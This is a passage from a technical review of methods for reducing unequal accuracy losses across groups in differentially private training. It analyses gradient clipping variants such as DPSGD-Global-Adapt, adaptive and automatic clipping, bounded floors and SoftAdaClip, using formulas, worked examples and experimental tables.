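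The theorem also leaves out the method's main drawback, which is that it shrinks the gradients relative to the noise. This matters a great deal in real training, but the theorem covers only the limit of infinitely small steps, where noise has no effect. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that noise affects training with steps of ordinary size, and that private training usually stops before it converges because the privacy budget runs out.

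Their experiments are consistent with such a drawback. On MNIST at ε = 2.32, DPSGD-Global was 95% accurate and DP-SGD 96%. On the CIFAR-10 colour photographs at ε = 1.96, accuracy was 43.5% with DPSGD-Global, 47.6% with DP-SGD and 61.3% without privacy. DPSGD-Global clearly improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average mismatch from 20.0 percentage points under DP-SGD to 3.3. None of these experiments compared groups of people, and the method attracted attention as a fairness remedy only when Esipova and colleagues connected it to gradient misalignment.

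### DPSGD-Global-Adapt: clipping them instead

Esipova and colleagues made two changes. Groups that suffer under DP-SGD often have long gradients, so discarding the longest ones could hurt exactly the people the method should help. DPSGD-Global-Adapt shortens these gradients to length C instead:

$$\bar g_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{C}{Z}\,g_i & \text{if } \|g_i\|\le Z\\[2mm] \dfrac{C}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i & \text{if } \|g_i\|>Z.\end{cases}$$

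With Z = 5, the average in the example is (0.18, 0.1). It points 29 degrees away from the majority's gradient, compared with 48 degrees without clipping and 6 under DP-SGD. Its direction still differs from that of the unclipped average because the algorithm multiplies the majority's gradients by 0.2 and the minority's by 0.1.

The other change is that Z moves during training. A large Z prevents misalignment but shrinks every gradient, and a value that suits the start of training may be far too large later. After each step, the algorithm counts the gradients longer than τZ, where τ is a tolerance close to 1, adds noise to the count, and uses the result to update Z:

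$$\tilde b=\frac{1}{|B|}\Big(\#\{i:\|g_i\|>\tau Z\}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma_2^2)\Big),\qquad Z\leftarrow Z\,e^{\tilde b-\eta_Z}.$$

|B| is the batch size and η_Z is a constant that Esipova and colleagues set to 0.1 on every dataset. If no gradient exceeds τZ, Z shrinks by about 10% per step, so it can fall from 50 to 1 in about 40 steps. If more than 10% of the gradients exceed τZ, Z tends to grow. The multiplicative form comes from a rule that Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*. It works even when the starting value is wrong by orders of magnitude.

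Under Esipova and colleagues' rule, Z settles where about 10% of gradients exceed τZ, although they describe the aim as keeping Z above the longest gradient in the batch. For a batch of 256 and σ₂ = 10, their high-probability limit allows about 46 gradients to exceed τZ. In the unbalanced MNIST data, a batch contains only two or three images of the digit 8, so the rule could clip all of them without raising Z. In the two-group example with τ = 1, the minority makes up exactly the tolerated 10%, so Z would on average stay at 5 instead of rising to 10. With a slightly smaller minority, Z would shrink. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* documents cases in which such bounds fall to tiny values.

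In the experiments, however, the rule largely achieved its purpose. Esipova and colleagues measured the excessive risk from misalignment at individual steps. Both global methods removed nearly all of it on Adult and reduced it sharply on the other datasets. Any remaining clipping seems to have changed the direction of the average gradient only slightly.

### The privacy cost of the count

DPSGD-Global-Adapt uses the data twice per step, once for the gradients and once for the count, and the privacy accountant has to include both. One person's record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. The noise on that sum has standard deviation σ₁C, so the record shifts it by at most 1/σ₁ standard deviations. The same record changes the count by at most 1, which is 1/σ₂ standard deviations. The two noises are independent, so by Pythagoras the combined shift is at most

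$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^{-2}+\sigma_2^{-2}}$$

standard deviations. A single noisy sum would allow the same shift if its noise multiplier were

$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}=\left(\sigma_1^{-2}+\sigma_2^{-2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The accountant can therefore treat each step as an ordinary DP-SGD step with the multiplier σ_eff. If σ₂ = 10σ₁, then σ_eff = σ₁/√1.01, which is about 0.5% less than σ₁. To keep the same guarantee, the developer would have to add about 0.5% more noise to the gradients.

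The count adds little to the privacy loss because the method tolerates a very noisy count. With σ₂ = 10 and batches of 256, the noise changes the measured fraction by about 4 percentage points in a typical step, and these errors tend to average out over many steps. Esipova and colleagues reported the same ε as for DP-SGD to three significant figures.

Andrew and colleagues further reduced the extra noise needed by recording each person as +½ or −½ instead of 1 or 0, so that adding or removing someone changes the total by only half as much. With 100 people per step, a count noise of 5 and a target noise multiplier of 1, they needed a multiplier of about 1.005 on the model updates, which is again 0.5% more noise.

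### Equivalence to a larger clipping bound

DPSGD-Global-Adapt looks like a new way of treating gradients, but each of its updates is an ordinary DP-SGD update with different settings. Both cases of its rule can be written as one:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{C}{Z}\cdot g_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{Z}{\|g_i\|}\right).$$

The part after the dot is DP-SGD's own clipping rule with Z as the clipping bound. Substituting this into the update and taking C/Z outside the brackets gives

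$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta\,C/Z}{qN}\Big(\sum_i g_i\min\!\big(1,\tfrac{Z}{\|g_i\|}\big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma_1^2Z^2I)\Big).$$

This is DP-SGD with clipping bound Z and learning rate ηC/Z, so the original bound C only rescales the learning rate. Bu and colleagues noticed the same redundancy in DPSGD-Global and recommended setting C to 1. DPSGD-Global is equivalent to DP-SGD only in steps where no gradient's norm exceeds Z, because it discards gradients above that bound and DP-SGD does not.

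*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* writes DPSGD-Global-Adapt as DP-SGD with an adaptive clipping bound, dividing each clipped gradient by that bound. In the journal version of *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Bu (2023) attributes better calibration to a large clipping bound.

The equivalence implies a trade-off, because a larger bound reduces clipping but increases the noise. Gradients that were already short therefore become weaker relative to the noise. The table shows this for the two-group example with C = 1 and σ₁ = 1, where the noise in each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 0.01. The last two columns show each coordinate divided by this standard deviation.

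| Method | Average gradient | Angle from majority's gradient | Majority signal to noise | Minority signal to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | (0.9, 1.0) | 48° | – | – |
| DP-SGD | (0.9, 0.1) | 6° | 90 | 10 |
| DPSGD-Global, Z = 5 | (0.18, 0) | 0° | 18 | 0 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt, Z = 5 | (0.18, 0.1) | 29° | 18 | 10 |
| Either global method, Z = 10 | (0.09, 0.1) | 48° | 9 | 10 |
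| Either global method, Z = 100 | (0.009, 0.01) | 48° | 0.9 | 1 |

Global scaling weakens the majority's signal relative to the noise but never strengthens the minority's. This holds whenever Z is at least C, because neither method leaves a gradient longer than DP-SGD would. Once Z exceeds every gradient's length, increasing it further weakens both groups' signals without improving the direction.

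The method helps because it allows a higher learning rate. With Z = 10 and a learning rate ten times as high, the average step is the same as it would be without clipping. With DP-SGD's bound of 1 and the same increase in learning rate, the minority's parameter would move by the right amount, but the majority's would move ten times too far and training might become unstable. Both updates would contain the same amount of noise.

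That noise is ten times the noise in the original DP-SGD update. The noise term in Tran and colleagues' formula for excessive risk grows with the square of the learning rate, so that term would be 100 times as large. Global scaling therefore makes sense only if misalignment does more damage than the extra noise. Whether it does probably depends on the model and the data, especially on how much longer the minority's gradients are than the majority's.

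### Results on four datasets

Esipova and colleagues compared both methods with DP-SGD and with two remedies that require group labels. DPSGD-F, by Xu and colleagues, clips each group's gradients to that group's own bound. FairLens, by Tran and colleagues, penalises unequal harm in the training loss. Esipova and colleagues used FairLens only in the census experiments because its code could not handle the ten digit classes or the networks used for photographs.

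The experiments used small convolutional networks on MNIST and CelebA, a network with two hidden layers on Adult, and logistic regression on Dutch. Adult was sampled to include about 14,000 men and 14,000 women. Every model was trained with five random seeds, and the tables show the average accuracies in percent and the privacy cost gaps in percentage points.

| Method | MNIST digit 2 | MNIST digit 8 | MNIST gap | CelebA without eyeglasses | CelebA with eyeglasses | CelebA gap |
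|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 98.0 | 84.3 | – | 95.8 | 89.7 | – |
| DP-SGD | 89.0 | 26.3 | 48.9 | 86.5 | 74.0 | 6.4 |
| DPSGD-F | 89.5 | 59.3 | 16.4 | 91.8 | 79.7 | 6.0 |
| DPSGD-Global | 90.6 | 62.0 | 14.8 | 93.1 | 82.5 | 4.5 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 92.0 | 65.5 | 12.8 | 94.2 | 84.5 | 3.6 |

The privacy guarantee was ε = 5.90 on MNIST and ε = 2.49 on CelebA. On the census datasets, it was ε = 3.41 for Adult and ε = 2.27 for Dutch.

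| Method | Adult men | Adult women | Adult gap | Dutch men | Dutch women | Dutch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 80.5 | 92.2 | – | 79.9 | 86.9 | – |
| DP-SGD | 69.9 | 88.5 | 6.9 | 76.0 | 86.4 | 3.4 |
| FairLens | 68.8 | 88.5 | 7.9 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 1.4 |
| DPSGD-F | 78.0 | 89.4 | 0.2 | 78.9 | 86.6 | 0.7 |
| DPSGD-Global | 78.5 | 89.9 | 0.2 | 79.0 | 86.5 | 0.4 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 80.7 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 79.4 | 86.7 | 0.2 |

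DPSGD-Global-Adapt was more accurate than DP-SGD for every group on every dataset, so it did not narrow the gaps by making one group worse. On Adult, accuracy was essentially the same as without privacy. The rare digit's accuracy rose by 39 points but remained 19 points below its non-private level, and the difference between groups' accuracy losses was still large, at 12.8 points.

Both global methods had a significantly smaller privacy cost gap than DP-SGD at the 5% level. With only five runs, a difference is significant only if it goes the same way in all five. The advantage over DPSGD-F is less clear. DPSGD-Global-Adapt was significantly more accurate, but Esipova and colleagues do not report a significant difference in the gaps. On MNIST, the excessive risk gap was 0.60 for DPSGD-Global-Adapt and 0.56 for DPSGD-F, a difference within the margin of error. Matching DPSGD-F is still useful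 because DPSGD-Global-Adapt, unlike DPSGD-F, needs no group labels.

The gap in loss sometimes shrank more than the gap in accuracy. On CelebA, the excessive risk gap fell by about three-quarters, from 0.61 to 0.15, while the privacy cost gap fell by less than half. Better calibration may explain part of this, because a confident wrong answer adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one, but both reduce accuracy equally.

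### How much of the gain comes from scaling

If DPSGD-Global-Adapt is equivalent to DP-SGD with a larger bound and a different learning rate, then the tables compare two groups of settings for DP-SGD. Esipova and colleagues ran the DP-SGD baseline with only one bound and one learning rate on each dataset. Its learning rate was 0.01 on both the image datasets and Adult, while DPSGD-Global-Adapt used 0.1 on the image datasets and 0.2 on Adult. The tables therefore don't show whether DP-SGD would have done as well with a larger fixed bound and a suitable learning rate.

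The comparison is cleaner on Adult, where DPSGD-Global used a learning rate of 1 with C = 0.5 and Z = 50. Unless it discarded many gradients, this is the same as DP-SGD with a bound of 50 and a learning rate of 0.01, which the baseline also used. The only real difference would then be the increase in the bound from 0.5 to 50, and men's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.5%. This supports the idea that heavy clipping was the problem, but it also suggests that a developer could get most of the benefit by raising the clipping bound in ordinary DP-SGD.

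On MNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ordinary DP-SGD model was more accurate than DPSGD-Global-Adapt on both digits, with 77% on the 8. The networks and learning rates differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that much of the 39-point gain was due to a poorly trained baseline. When Demelius and colleagues varied the settings of both methods, DPSGD-Global-Adapt was not reliably fairer than DP-SGD, though it was rarely worse.

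At the end of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's run, the average gradient for the digit 8 was still longer than 100, the value of Z that Esipova and colleagues used for DPSGD-Global. With gradients that long, DPSGD-Global would have discarded most images of the digit. Since it scored 62% on the 8, the digit's gradients were probably much shorter for at least part of its training, either because the network was different or because global scaling let the model learn the digit before its gradients could grow.

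Esipova and colleagues measured much higher excessive risk from noise under the global methods than under DP-SGD, as the higher learning rates would predict, yet the global methods still produced better models. They take this as further evidence for the importance of misalignment and conclude that preventing it should take priority over reducing noise. The result shows that the extra noise didn't outweigh the global methods' benefits on these datasets. But a higher learning rate also lets a model learn more in a fixed number of steps, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of better direction from the benefit of faster training.

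### Bias that remains

Esipova and colleagues warned that global scaling leaves any bias in the non-private model in place, and their results support this. On Adult, DPSGD-Global-Adapt had a privacy cost gap of zero but was still 11.6 points more accurate on women than on men, almost the same difference as without privacy. On Dutch, the difference was 7.0 points without privacy and 7.3 with DPSGD-Global-Adapt.

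## Adapting the clipping bound during training

The moving threshold in DPSGD-Global-Adapt comes from adaptive clipping, which Andrew and colleagues designed so that developers would not have to tune the clipping bound by hand. The best bound depends on the learning rate, the network and the length of training, and it changes as the gradients shrink, so adaptive clipping adjusts the bound after every step. The method was not designed to improve fairness, and it can make the accuracy losses more unequal if the data contain a minority that is hard to learn.

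### A bound that follows the typical gradient

The developer first chooses a target γ, the fraction of gradients that should be longer than the bound. A common choice is one half, which makes the bound follow the median length. After each DP-SGD step, the algorithm takes a noisy count of the gradients longer than the current bound C, much as DPSGD-Global-Adapt does for its threshold, and divides it by the batch size. Call the result b̃.
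The next bound is

$$C_{\text{next}}=C\,e^{\eta_C(\tilde b-\gamma)} .$$

The constant η_C controls how fast the bound moves. With η_C = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the bound falls by about 10% if no gradient exceeds it and rises by about 10% if all of them do. The noisy count adds very little to the privacy loss, as the calculation for DPSGD-Global-Adapt showed.

As a model learns the majority, the majority's gradients shrink. If the majority makes up more than half the data, the median gradient comes from the majority, so a clipping bound that tracks the median shrinks too, even if the minority's gradients stay large.

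### When the mean becomes a majority vote

Zhao, Rehn and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* with an example small enough to solve by hand. They estimate the mean of a dataset in which 60% of the points are 0 and 40% are 1, so the true mean is 0.4. They use gradient steps on the squared error and add no privacy noise.

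If the current estimate is m, each point at 0 pulls it down with force m, and each point at 1 pulls it up with force 1 − m. Clipping limits each pull to C. The estimate stops moving when the two sides balance:

$$0.4\,\min(1-m,\,C)=0.6\,\min(m,\,C).$$

At the true mean, the largest pull is 0.6, so a bound of 0.6 or more clips nothing and the estimate is correct. A smaller bound C limits only the minority's pull. The two groups then balance when 0.4C = 0.6m, so the estimate m is 2C/3. For example, the estimate is 0.2 with a bound of 0.3, and 0.02 with a bound of 0.03. As C approaches zero, every point pulls equally hard regardless of its distance, and the estimate approaches the majority's value of 0.

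An adaptive bound with γ = 0.5 moves toward that result. Once C is below 0.6 and the estimate has settled at 2C/3, only the minority's pulls exceed the bound, so the measured fraction is 0.4. This is below the target, so the rule lowers C. The estimate then falls to the new 2C/3, the fraction is still 0.4, and the rule lowers C again. With η_C = 0.2, C shrinks by 2% per step and halves about every 35 steps. If C falls too fast for the estimate to stay below it, the majority's pulls exceed C too, and C rises for a while. But the majority's clipped pulls still outweigh the minority's by 0.6C to 0.4C, so the estimate keeps falling.

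A target below 0.4 would prevent the collapse, because the minority's gradients would then push the bound up. Zhao and colleagues recommend a γ well above 0.6 for this example, which is right only if γ is the fraction of gradients below the bound. They describe γ both ways, but in their update rule it is the fraction above. Under either definition, the developer would need to know the minority's size in advance. Protecting a minority of 1% would require a target below 0.01, and a noisy count estimates such an extreme quantile poorly.

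The problem is more general than this example. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (Shulgin and Richtárik, 2024) studies an idealised version of the rule in which the bound is an exact quantile of the gradient lengths. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed quantile leaves an error that never disappears. Changing the quantile on a suitable schedule controls the error and lets training converge at close to the best possible rate.

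In a neural network, the collapse can harm the minority even if it doesn't weaken the minority's own contribution. Suppose the 90 majority gradients in the earlier two-group example have shrunk from (1, 0) to (0.01, 0), while the 10 minority gradients are still (0, 10). With C = 1, the average clipped gradient is (0.009, 0.1), so the step mostly serves the minority. A median target would lower C to about 0.01. Zhao and colleagues divide every clipped gradient by C to keep the steps from shrinking with the bound. The average then becomes (0.9, 0.1), in which the minority's part is unchanged but the majority's is 100 times larger. This harms the minority if the groups compete for the same parameters, as in the mean-estimation example, or if the oversized majority steps force the developer to lower the learning rate.

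### Automatic clipping

A bound near zero gives almost every gradient the same length. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, proposed doing nearly that on purpose:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|+\kappa},$$

where κ is a small constant, 0.01 by default. No rescaled gradient is longer than 1, so the usual noise gives the usual guarantee and there is no bound to tune.

One good reason to remove the clipping bound is that accuracy can depend heavily on its value. For one network trained on the ImageNet photographs, doubling the bound lowered accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it lowered accuracy to 0.1%. The best results for large models often came from bounds as small as 0.1. A bound of that size clipped every gradient at every step when training GPT-2, a language model. DP-SGD was then already giving all gradients the same length, so the bound only multiplied the learning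 rate. In tests with another language model, tuning took a fifth as much work without the bound. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes the method's accuracy gain over ordinary clipping as slight.

With automatic clipping, the model loses information about which examples it still fits badly. The constant κ keeps longer gradients only slightly longer, so lengths of 1 and 10 become 0.990 and 0.999. In the mean-estimation example, it gives an estimate of about 0.02 instead of 0.4.

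Without κ, training can also stall. If half the points were at 0 and half at 1, their pulls would cancel at every estimate between 0 and 1, so the estimate would not move. Bu and colleagues call this a "lazy region". Adding κ removes it by making short gradients pull less.

They also proved that automatic clipping converges at the same asymptotic rate as ordinary training. The proof assumes that the gradients of individual examples are distributed symmetrically around their average, but a minority can easily make that assumption false. At the true mean in the example, 60% of the gradients lie 0.4 to one side of the average and 40% lie 0.6 to the other.

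Another of their arguments has the same weakness from a fairness point of view. They show that, among all ways of scaling gradients to a given maximum length, giving each one the full length produces the update with the largest inner product with the unclipped gradient, provided that no example's gradient opposes the total. The best scaling factor for an opposing gradient is zero. A method designed only to maximize overall progress would therefore ignore a minority whose gradients conflict with the majority's.

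### A floor under the bound

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is a minimum value for the adaptive bound, C_LB:

$$C_{\text{next}}=\max\!\big(C_{LB},\;C\,e^{\eta_C(\tilde b-\gamma)}\big).$$

Applying the minimum uses no data, so it doesn't increase the privacy loss. In the mean-estimation example, a minimum of 0.6 restores the true mean, while a minimum of 0.3 raises the estimate only to 0.2. The right minimum depends on how long the minority's gradients are, which a developer usually won't know.

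They tested the method on five datasets. Skewed MNIST is the unbalanced MNIST of the earlier experiments, here with about 600 training images of the digit 8. Fashion MNIST has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten equally common classes, some of which, such as shirts, coats and pullovers, are easy to confuse. The other three are CelebA and the census datasets Adult and Dutch, all with sex as the protected attribute. The models were a two-layer convolutional network, the larger ResNet-18, and logistic regression for the census data.

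Zhao and colleagues mainly compared against a constant bound, automatic clipping and unbounded adaptive clipping. They tuned the learning rate separately for every method, which Esipova and colleagues had not done for their DP-SGD baseline. Zhao and colleagues chose the settings with the best average accuracy across classes and averaged the results of ten runs. The table shows the two-layer network's accuracy on the worst class, in percent.

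| Method | Fashion, ε = 1 | Fashion, ε = 2 | Fashion, ε = 4 | Skewed, ε = 1 | Skewed, ε = 2 | Skewed, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bound | 39.4 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 72.4 |
| Unbounded adaptive | 41.1 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 71.5 | 64.3 |
| Automatic clipping | 40.6 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 65.7 | 74.2 | 73.0 |
| Adaptive, floor of 0.1 | 43.5 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 68.3 | 75.3 | 77.1 |
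| Adaptive, tuned floor | 48.9 | 59.4 | 54.6 | 70.1 | 78.2 | 78.9 |

Zhao and colleagues summarise the improvement on these two datasets as more than 10 percentage points over unbounded adaptive clipping, 7 over automatic clipping and 5 over a constant bound. Across the twelve combinations of dataset, network and ε, the gains range from 5 to 26 points over unbounded adaptive clipping, from 2 to 49 over automatic clipping and from 0.5 to 22 over a constant bound. The tuned floor had the highest worst-class accuracy in all twelve combinations, and its average accuracy across classes was never more than 0.6 points below the best alternative.

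Automatic clipping did worst on the larger network, ResNet-18. On Skewed MNIST at ε = 4, it reached 28% accuracy on the worst class, compared with 60% for a constant bound and 72% for the tuned floor. With the small network, it beat the constant bound on Skewed MNIST at every ε, so discarding gradient lengths is not always harmful.

The tuned floor brought clear gains on digits and clothes, but the evidence is much weaker for groups of people. On Adult and Dutch, the differences between the tuned floor and a constant bound were not statistically significant. On Adult at ε = 0.1, accuracy was 92.1% for women and 80.5% for men with the tuned floor, compared with 91.9% and 80.3% with the constant bound. On CelebA, where the task was to detect eyeglasses, the tuned floor gave a good balance of accuracy for both sexes.

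The Adult figures also add to the suspicion that Esipova and colleagues' DP-SGD baseline was poorly tuned. Although the models and samples differed, training with a tuned constant bound at ε = 0.1 nearly matched the accuracy of their non-private model. Their baseline had a far looser privacy guarantee, yet its accuracy for men was more than 10 points below that of the non-private model.

The experiments test DPSGD-Global-Adapt less directly. Zhao and colleagues counted gradients longer than 2.5C and set the target γ to 0.5, so their bound settles at about 40% of the median length and clips more than half the gradients. Esipova and colleagues used a target of 0.1, which keeps the bound much higher and, with a tolerance close to 1, would avoid the collapse in the mean-estimation example.

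Once an adaptive bound reaches its floor and stays there, the method is the same as using a constant bound, so it is not obvious why it should work better than a well-chosen constant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the adaptive rule helps by tracking the longer gradients early in training.

### Clipping bias against noise

Large models do very well with small clipping bounds, even though small bounds can hurt minorities, because of the trade-off between clipping and noise. Clipping introduces a bias that averaging cannot remove, but a larger bound increases the variance of the update.

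The mean-estimation example shows the trade-off. For a bound below 0.6, the bias is 0.4 − 2C/3. Suppose privacy noise also gives the final estimate a standard deviation of sC, where s depends on the noise multiplier and the amount of data. The expected squared error is

$$\Big(0.4-\tfrac{2C}{3}\Big)^2+s^2C^2,$$

which is smallest at C = 0.6/(1 + 2.25s²). With no noise the best bound is 0.6, and with s = 1 it is about 0.18, which gives an average estimate of 0.12. A developer who minimises the overall error would therefore clip the minority heavily when there is a lot of noise, even without any adaptive rule.

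Zhao and colleagues, citing Rehn and colleagues (2026), argue that the best clipping bound depends on whether noise or bias causes more of the error. Small bounds help when noise causes most of it. Zhao and colleagues believe bias mattered more in their own experiments, because clipping removes more from the long gradients of a difficult class, and worst-class accuracy depends on that class alone.

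They also list strong privacy guarantees among the conditions under which clipping bias can become important. A stronger guarantee requires more noise, which leaves a neural network less well fitted, so its gradients stay larger and the same bound clips more of them. The formula above suggests the opposite because it treats the gradients as fixed, so more noise only lowers the best bound.

### The cost of another setting

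The floor is another setting to tune, and private tuning uses some of the privacy budget. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by drawing the number of tuning trials at random and including the privacy budget used by tuning in the total ε. On Skewed MNIST at a total ε of 1.74, automatic clipping reached 53% accuracy on the worst class, compared with 40% for the adaptive method with a floor and 20% for a constant bound. At 2.92, the method with a floor reached 73% and automatic clipping 65%. On Fashion MNIST, automatic clipping did better at total ε values of 6.3 and 8.0, and the method with a floor did better from 9.8 upwards.

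Automatic clipping does better at small tuning budgets because it has no clipping setting to tune, so a few random trials are more likely to find a good combination. On the two census datasets, the floor was ahead throughout by less than a point.

Setting the floor to 0.1 avoids the additional search. In the earlier experiments without private tuning, this fixed value gave higher worst-class accuracy than all three baselines in eleven of the twelve combinations. The exception was ResNet-18 on Fashion MNIST at ε = 2, where it scored 35% and a constant bound scored 39%. The fixed value scored up to 8 points lower than a tuned floor. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.1 after examining results on the same datasets, so its performance on new data is uncertain.

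### Smoothing the cut-off

Even with a well-chosen bound, ordinary clipping gives a gradient just above the bound the same length as one a hundred times longer. Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, replaced this hard cut with a smooth curve and kept the adaptive bound:

$$\bar g_i=g_i\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{C}{\|g_i\|+10^{-6}}\right).$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input when the input is small and close to 1 when the input is large. Very short gradients therefore stay almost unchanged, and very long ones end up with a length close to C. The clipped gradient is never longer than C, so the usual privacy guarantee applies.

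The smooth curve preserves differences in gradient length only near the bound. With C = 1, gradients of length 1.1 and 1.2 become 0.79 and 0.82 instead of both becoming 1. Gradients of length 20 and 1,000 become 0.999 and 1.000, so that difference is still lost. The curve also shortens every gradient at least slightly more than a hard cut does. In the original two-group example, the average becomes (0.69, 0.10), which points 8 degrees away from the majority's gradient, compared with 6 degrees under DP-SGD and 48 degrees without clipping.

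Soleymani and colleagues tested the method on two health datasets and on Adult, with ε = 8 and five runs per setting. For MIMIC-III, a language model predicted the length of a hospital stay from the discharge summary. For eICU, a small network predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in a sample where half had died. They tried a simple and a more complex network on Adult. They compared the groups' losses rather than their accuracies. The table shows how much the average loss gap between groups shrank, with the starting bound in brackets. A negative figure means the gap grew.

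| Dataset and model | Reduction compared with DP-SGD (%) | Reduction compared with adaptive clipping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| eICU (0.1) | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| MIMIC-III (0.1) | 25.2 | 12.5 |
| Adult, complex network (0.1) | 37.5 | 25.9 |
| Adult, simple network (0.1) | −11.7 | −9.5 |
| Adult, simple network (0.05) | 78.5 | 8.4 |
| Adult, simple network (0.01) | 87.3 | 16.5 |

Across all comparisons, SoftAdaClip had significantly smaller loss gaps than both alternatives, while adaptive clipping alone did not differ significantly from DP-SGD. But the headline 87% reduction comes from a comparison with a DP-SGD model that had barely learned the task. Its F1 score, which measures how well a model identifies its target class on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.01, compared with 0.81 for both adaptive methods.

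The eICU result is also less impressive than it looks. SoftAdaClip halved the loss gap between older and younger patients compared with adaptive clipping, but it also nearly halved the overall loss, so the gap only fell from 22% of the overall loss to 21%. Despite the lower loss, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 78.5% to 77.9%. The gap between men and women for the complex Adult network changed similarly, from 48% of the overall loss to 47%. SoftAdaClip may therefore have made the models less confident in their wrong answers while barely changing the groups' losses relative to each other.

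Soleymani and colleagues also compare SoftAdaClip's results on Adult with those Esipova and colleagues had reported for DPSGD-Global-Adapt. SoftAdaClip had a smaller gap in loss between men and women, 0.17 against 0.21, but its loss was higher for both groups. It was 0.36 for women and 0.53 for men, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for DPSGD-Global-Adapt.

To test smoothing without the adaptive bound, Soleymani and colleagues combined the smooth curve with a constant bound. This version had a smaller loss gap than DP-SGD in 6 of 13 comparisons and a larger one in 7, so smoothing alone did not reliably reduce the gap. Judging from the formula, this may be because the curve and the hard cut treat gradients almost identically when most are many times longer than the bound. The two differ most for gradients about as long as the bound, and an adaptive bound stays closer to the typical gradient length.

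The simple Adult network shows the risk of shortening gradients near the bound. Soleymani and colleagues attribute the larger gap at a starting bound of 0.1 to the curve further shortening gradients that were already short. Lower starting bounds solved the problem, but adaptive clipping was supposed to make such tuning unnecessary.

### Lowering the bound on a schedule

An adaptive threshold can also grow too large. Chilukoti, Hossen and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with DPSGD-Global-Adapt and found that the threshold Z rose exponentially towards the end of training (*DP-SGD-Global-Adapt-V2-S*, 2023). This made most gradients tiny relative to the noise.

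Their variant lowers Z in steps on a schedule fixed in advance. This avoids the noisy count and the small privacy loss it adds, but Z no longer adapts to the gradients. For gradients longer than Z, the variant uses a different clipping rule intended to keep the update closer to the true average. It also lowers the noise multiplier in steps, so the model receives less noise late in training.

Reducing the noise increases the privacy loss from those later steps. In the accounting method that Chilukoti and colleagues use, a step with noise multiplier σ adds 1/(2σ²) to the total, before any reduction for random sampling. Halving the noise therefore quadruples a step's privacy loss, and the earlier steps need more noise to compensate.

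Chilukoti and colleagues report accuracy gains at ε = 1 of about 1% on MNIST, 0.7% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They also report that the privacy cost gap fell by 90% on unbalanced MNIST and by 61% on Thinwall, another unbalanced dataset. For Thinwall they also switched to focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, so the change in clipping may not explain all of the 61% reduction.

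The noise schedule may matter more than the threshold schedule. In versions that lowered the threshold Z but kept the noise multiplier constant, the average gradient length stayed flat throughout training, as it did under the original method. It fell only in versions that also reduced the noise.

*Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD* (2025) applies a similar schedule to ordinary DP-SGD on HAM10000, an unbalanced set of skin-lesion images. It divides training into stages and changes the clipping bound and the noise multiplier by a fixed factor at each new stage. The developer chooses the final bound in advance, so the bound cannot collapse towards zero as it can under adaptive clipping. If the final bound is too low, however, the majority's gradients would still outweigh the minority's.

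## Tuning, public pretraining and early stopping

A developer can also keep DP-SGD's clipping and noise as they are and change the training settings, the initial parameters, or when training stops. Tuning for accuracy and public pretraining need no group labels during training.

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* that poor settings may explain much of the unfairness that earlier experimenters attributed to privacy. Those experimenters had usually found a network and settings that worked well without privacy, then trained the same network with DP-SGD. Their private models were far less accurate than they could have been, so the comparison mixed the effects of privacy and poor settings.

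### Settings carried over from non-private training

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues used five datasets of personal records: Adult; two samples from the American Community Survey, one for predicting income and one for predicting employment; LSAC, which contains law school records and bar exam results; and Compas, which contains criminal records and later arrests. They searched over settings including the learning rate, batch size and network depth. The search had 288 combinations without privacy and 864 with it, because the private search also covered three clipping bounds.

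They chose the combination with the highest AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the overall AUC of three models and, in brackets, the difference between the best-served and worst-served combinations of sex and race.

| Dataset | Non-private | DP-SGD, reused settings | DP-SGD, tuned |
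|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.906 (0.126) | 0.848 (0.223) | 0.901 (0.184) |
| ACS Income | 0.888 (0.255) | 0.816 (0.350) | 0.882 (0.223) |
| ACS Employment | 0.884 (0.340) | 0.811 (0.313) | 0.870 (0.207) |
| LSAC | 0.834 (0.044) | 0.776 (0.042) | 0.796 (0.058) |
| Compas | 0.690 (0.116) | 0.535 (0.130) | 0.686 (0.082) |

The tuned private model had a higher AUC than the one with reused settings on every dataset, even though its final training run used ε = 5 and the other model's used ε = 27. Compared with the non-private model, it had a smaller AUC difference on three datasets. It also came closer to demographic parity on all five, to equalized odds on four, and to predictive parity on three. Predictive parity requires a model's positive predictions to be right equally often in every group.

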